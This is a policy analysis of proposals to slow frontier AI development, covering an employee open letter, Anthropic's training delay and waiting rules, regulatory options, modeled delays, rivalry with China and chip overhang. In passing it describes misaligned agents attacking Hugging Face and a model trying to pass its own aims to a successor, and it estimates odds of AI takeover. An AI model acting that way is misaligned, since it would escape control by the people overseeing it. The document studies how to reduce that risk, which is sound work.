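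Later that month, days after news of the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The list of signers had 1,171 names at one count and later passed 1,300. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early tally in which signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

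The signers agreed on having the option to slow AI development, but not on whether to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the wording was far too soft for a technology that might destroy civilization. The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI are worried about how fast it is developing, but weak evidence that slowing down would help, because people who doubt that could also sign it.

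Amodei signed, and in September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense to him because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment problems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, by contrast, were "an almost endless gold mine of insight." The commenter who thought acceleration had become harmful around GPT-3 reasoned similarly, but put the change at least three years earlier.

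Two developments had persuaded Amodei that it was time to act. Progress had become much faster since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

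Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, sets out five principles for legislation and some voluntary steps. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research may continue. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend that period.

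Anthropic's delay has serious weaknesses as a trial. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share filing, and its new products still came out before the stock listing. The author believes there was some delay, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But no version of the model was trained in November to compare with the one trained in January. Anthropic could partly make up for these weaknesses by publishing which security and alignment problems it fixed in the extra weeks, and how the fixes changed its test results.

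### Four ways to enforce a slower pace

A voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four rules that the US government could impose on all American frontier companies.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
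| Fixed shares of computing power | At least 70 percent serves customers and at least 25 percent goes to published safety research | Most of the extra time comes at lower capability levels, where it is worth less |
| Older models only | Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below, say, 1 percent a month | The assessors must be competent and resist pressure from companies |

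The project would start with the simplest rule, move to either the fixed shares or the older models, and work toward the limit on risk. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so a company could present capability research as safety research. The publication requirement discourages this because a company that has to publish its code and results gives every competitor any capability discovery it paid for.

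The limit on risk relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company can run its systems without unacceptable danger. Unlike a plain slowdown, it could give companies a strong reason to withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor. It could also let companies adopt safer but less efficient designs without falling behind competitors, since the rule would reward all of them for doing so.

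The AI Futures Project illustrated the benefit with the numbers that Gan later used. It estimated that an 18-month sprint at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a safety-case regime cuts this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project said it was "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The claim that the United States would stay ahead depends on the project's guess that the country could halt for about a year before losing its lead.

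The project translated 40 percent into an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. That works if the period still lasts 18 months, since

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42 percent.

If the regime stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, each company would have to stay below 0.6 percent a month. A regulator who sets a monthly limit also has to decide how many months it covers. Even the lower total is very high by the standards of other industries. The project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

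The 40 percent figure also assumes that the regime works well, and the project has become more doubtful that it would. In August it said that safety cases would need more preparation than the other options. By December it had argued in a post that safety cases were not the right way to pace AI at present, and it preferred limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. These limits are easier to check, but nobody has given a 40 percent estimate for them.

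### How much time the measures buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the day after Amodei's second essay, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), published a day later, reports Gould and Bostock's own runs of the project's latest takeoff model. The two sets of figures roughly agree, but this is not independent confirmation because both come from the same project's modeling.

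| Measure | What it delays | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
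| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's researchers keep working. They can test new methods on the models they already have, and they lose only the extra help that the new model would have given them. Suppose the new model would make research 6 percent faster. Having it six weeks late then costs

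42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of work. Even that loss can shrink if new chips arrive on schedule and speed up research in the meantime, because the lab then makes up the missing work at a faster pace. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay, but an estimate twice as large would still be less than a week.

Waiting rules lose much of their effect for the same reason. Gould and Bostock explain that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, and progress stops completely during each 14-day wait, the rule adds 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this as a generous estimate, and the takeoff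 model's figure of 37 days is less than half of it.

The waits have more effect late in the process, when a slightly older model is much worse. If AI's contribution doubles the speed of research every year, a lab using a 60-day-old model works about 11 percent more slowly than it otherwise would. If the speed doubles every 60 days, the lab works at half speed. This is useful because the rule slows progress most when progress is fastest. The larger effect later on also explains why a 14-day wait delays the automation of office work by about twice as long as the automation of AI research.

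Real delays could be shorter than those in the table. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might avoid much of the waiting.

The assumptions about AI progress matter even more. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a result will hold up in real use. AI that beats top experts then arrives in February 2029. Under the project's own assumption of faster improvement, it arrives in June 2027, which is 20 months earlier and a difference four times the longest delay in the table.

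The modeled delay is also a poor measure of what Anthropic gains from its six weeks. If the company uses them to make theft of the next model much harder, it could protect a lead of several months, even though dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. What Anthropic gives up is also hard to state in one number. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is right for the date on which Anthropic can sell its next model, but if Lifland's estimate is right, the company gives up very little of its lead in research.

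### Whether rivals gain

Some critics think even a small sacrifice is a mistake because they expect rivals to benefit. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) collects some of their reactions and says sarcastically that China will surely hold its models back too. It notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, and that in September a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, had described "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued instead that rules aimed only at laboratories rich enough to afford large legal teams would let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out. He also thought Amodei had no plan for keeping the regulators honest.

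Other laboratories have copied the easier steps. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising evaluators employee-like access, though both companies have been giving less access than they promised. Meta's leaders were divided from the start. On the day its chief scientist signed the July letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. This record gives some support to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which companies match one another's good practices. But a company gives up much less of its lead by admitting evaluators than by holding back a model.

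Governments have responded similarly. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that Washington has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither measure slows AI development, and Trump was still opposing robust regulation eleven days before the second essay. In China, *Qiushi* published its warning that same month. Semafor notes that the country's top diplomat had said earlier in the year that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organization. Those statements express concern and a wish to cooperate, but they don't commit any Chinese laboratory to slow down.

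A legal wait of 60 to 90 days could delay American companies by up to five months. If China did not slow down at all, that would use up most of a lead of about seven months. The AI Futures Project gives reasons to expect a smaller loss. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. American security is also poor enough that if a company raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterward. A company that moved more slowly and improved its security could end up with a larger lead when it matters most.

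The project adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. This makes a short slowdown less risky, provided that officials can measure the gap well. Estimates of the gap in 2026 ranged from two to eight months, so the government would need to keep a wide safety margin.

### How long a slowdown would have to last

Most of the people in this dispute want AI to slow down at some point, but disagree about when and for how long. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two advancing alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

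Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Since the American lead is far shorter than the time needed, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

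Amodei and Lifland disagree largely because they make different guesses about how quickly safety research reduces risk. If the risk starts at 75 percent and research halves the cumulative hazard every six months, two extra years bring the risk down to about 8 percent, which supports Amodei. If each halving takes four years instead, two extra years leave the risk at about 62 percent, and reaching 8 percent takes 16 years. No domestic slowdown could last that long, so at that rate Lifland is right that only an international agreement would be enough.

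Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the objection about authoritarian states. If Amodei would still refuse, his case must rest on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief in the essay. He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would advance the frontier by itself.

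Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not anyone else does. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 doesn't remove the danger. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 would have described Amodei's offer more fairly than 50.

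That principle is hard to dispute, but a lone halt would delay the frontier only by the few months that separate American companies. The stronger argument for stopping alone is that it would alarm the public and governments into acting, a strategy supporters call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness." The six-week delay barely tests this strategy, because postponing one training run while still selling products doesn't send the same message as giving up the business. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

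Paul Christiano's position has also changed a lot since 2015, when he was highly uncertain whether faster progress was good or bad. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. This followed METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. If Christiano is right about the timing, a four-week delay would come much too late to matter by itself, and so would most legislation.

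The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, thinks there is too little evidence to justify slowing down now. It accepts that companies are automating AI research, but is much less certain how this affects overall progress and how dangerous it is. It proposes that the government set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff either to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Progress under this version of pacing could still be much faster than it is today. In the meantime, the IFP wants better measurement, technology for verifying agreements, and a longer American lead.

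This approach does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, but it may act too late. Members of the AI Futures Project agree that the most important time to slow down starts when AI fully automates coding, which they expect between 2027 and 2030. But they warn that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached that level, it may already have passed a more dangerous one. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing before AI fully automates coding would help, but they all favor trying a moderate slowdown now, so that companies and officials learn how to slow down before they need to. Anthropic's 14-day rule is useful mainly as this kind of practice.

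### Whether unused chips cancel the benefit

An overhang could undo some of the benefit of a longer pause, because factories would keep making chips while AI development was paused. The AI Futures Project calls these spare chips "dry tinder" and considers them mainly a danger of long international deals, which could collapse and leave both sides free to develop AI as fast as they can.

Suppose, for a rough estimate, that computing power grows by 180 percent a year, as in ronbodkin's model, and the speed of progress rises with its square root. After a two-year pause, labs have 7.8 times as much computing power and work 2.8 times as fast. A sprint that would have taken 18 months if it started today then takes about eight. The pause delays the end of the sprint by 14 months instead of 24, and researchers have ten fewer months to study the most capable systems. After a six-week delay, computing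 power is only about 13 percent higher, so the overhang is small.

Those ten months have to be weighed against what researchers learn during the pause. If safety research halves the hazard every eight months, as Gan assumes for the usual level of effort, a two-year pause brings three halvings and the shorter sprint loses about one and a quarter, so the pause still helps. It helps far more if labs also give safety work their idle research chips, the same ones that make the later jump possible. At Gan's rate for a lab that does only safety research, two years bring about eight halvings.

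The result reverses if work on today's models teaches researchers almost nothing about stronger ones. The pause then contributes no halvings, and the hazard per step in the later sprint is up to 2.4 times what it would have been without a pause. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was another form of this argument. The overhang argument was therefore stronger when models were too weak to be worth studying, and it has weakened as they have begun to show the failures that researchers most need to understand.

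Using the chips for safety doesn't get rid of the overhang. Under the project's fixed shares, 5 percent of computing power goes to capability research. If the rule ended suddenly and a company raised that share to 50 percent, it would have ten times as much computing power for capability research the next day, even without new chips. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep either side from using the stockpile to race ahead if a treaty collapses. A domestic rule could instead raise the research share by a few percentage points at a time. Companies would take longer to return to full speed, and researchers would keep some of the months with stronger models that they would lose in a sudden restart.
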